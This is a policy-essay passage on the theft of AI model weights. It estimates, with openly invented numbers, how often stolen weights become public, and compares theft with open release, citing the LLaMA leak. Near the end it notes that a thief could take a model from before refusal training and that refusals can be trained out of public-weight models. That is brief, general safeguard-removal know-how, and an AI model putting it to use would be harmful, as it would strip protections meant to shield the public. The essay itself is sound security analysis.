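Governments also lose control of secrets. In 2016 and 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools widely believed to come from the NSA, and other hackers soon used them in attacks around the world. A government that shared stolen weights with several agencies and contractors would increase the number of people who could leak them, although those people would face much harsher punishment than a game collector. It could also release the weights for free, as Twitch's anonymous critic did with the company's source code, if it cared more about damaging a foreign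 company's business than about using the model.

Both views can be right about different thieves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 85 percent of thefts by hobbyists and criminals end with public weights, but only 10 percent of thefts by governments and rivals do. If governments and rivals commit 70 percent of successful thefts, about 33 percent of all thefts become public. If they commit only 30 percent, about 63 percent do. Nobody knows the real mix, and measuring game thefts more precisely would not reveal it.

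The stolen weights of a leading model in late 2026 seem more likely to stay private if a state is behind the theft, and more likely to become public if the thief is a hobbyist or an extortionist who has run out of buyers. Fewer hobbyists would probably try to run a very large model than tried to run LLaMA, but a criminal who can't run a model may still post it.

### Theft compared with open release

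The argument that a developer may as well release its weights because someone will steal them anyway works only if theft is nearly certain and the thief publishes them. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that someone steals a model while it still matters. If 33 percent of thefts lead to publication, as in the invented example, the chance that theft makes the weights public is about 7 percent. Even if every thief posted the files, the chance would be only 20 percent, compared with 100 percent under open release.

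The argument is stronger when the worry is one particular government. If that government can steal the weights whatever the developer does, keeping them closed doesn't deny it the model, though it still keeps the model from criminals and other governments. A private theft can also be worse than open release in one respect, because the thief gains an ability nobody else outside the company has, and defenders may not know they need to prepare for it.

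When stolen weights become public, the leak has all the harms of an open release but lacks some of the benefits. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, said that bad actors would use the leaked model while conscientious researchers respected Meta's copyright. Stanford researchers had trained a version called Alpaca to follow instructions, but withheld its weights while they talked to Meta. Emulator developers avoid leaked Nintendo code for much the same reason.

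A developer that plans an open release can test the model, remove abilities it considers too dangerous and choose when to release it. A thief might take a version from before the developer trained it to refuse harmful requests. People can train such refusals out of any model with public weights, but they wouldn't need to with a stolen early version.
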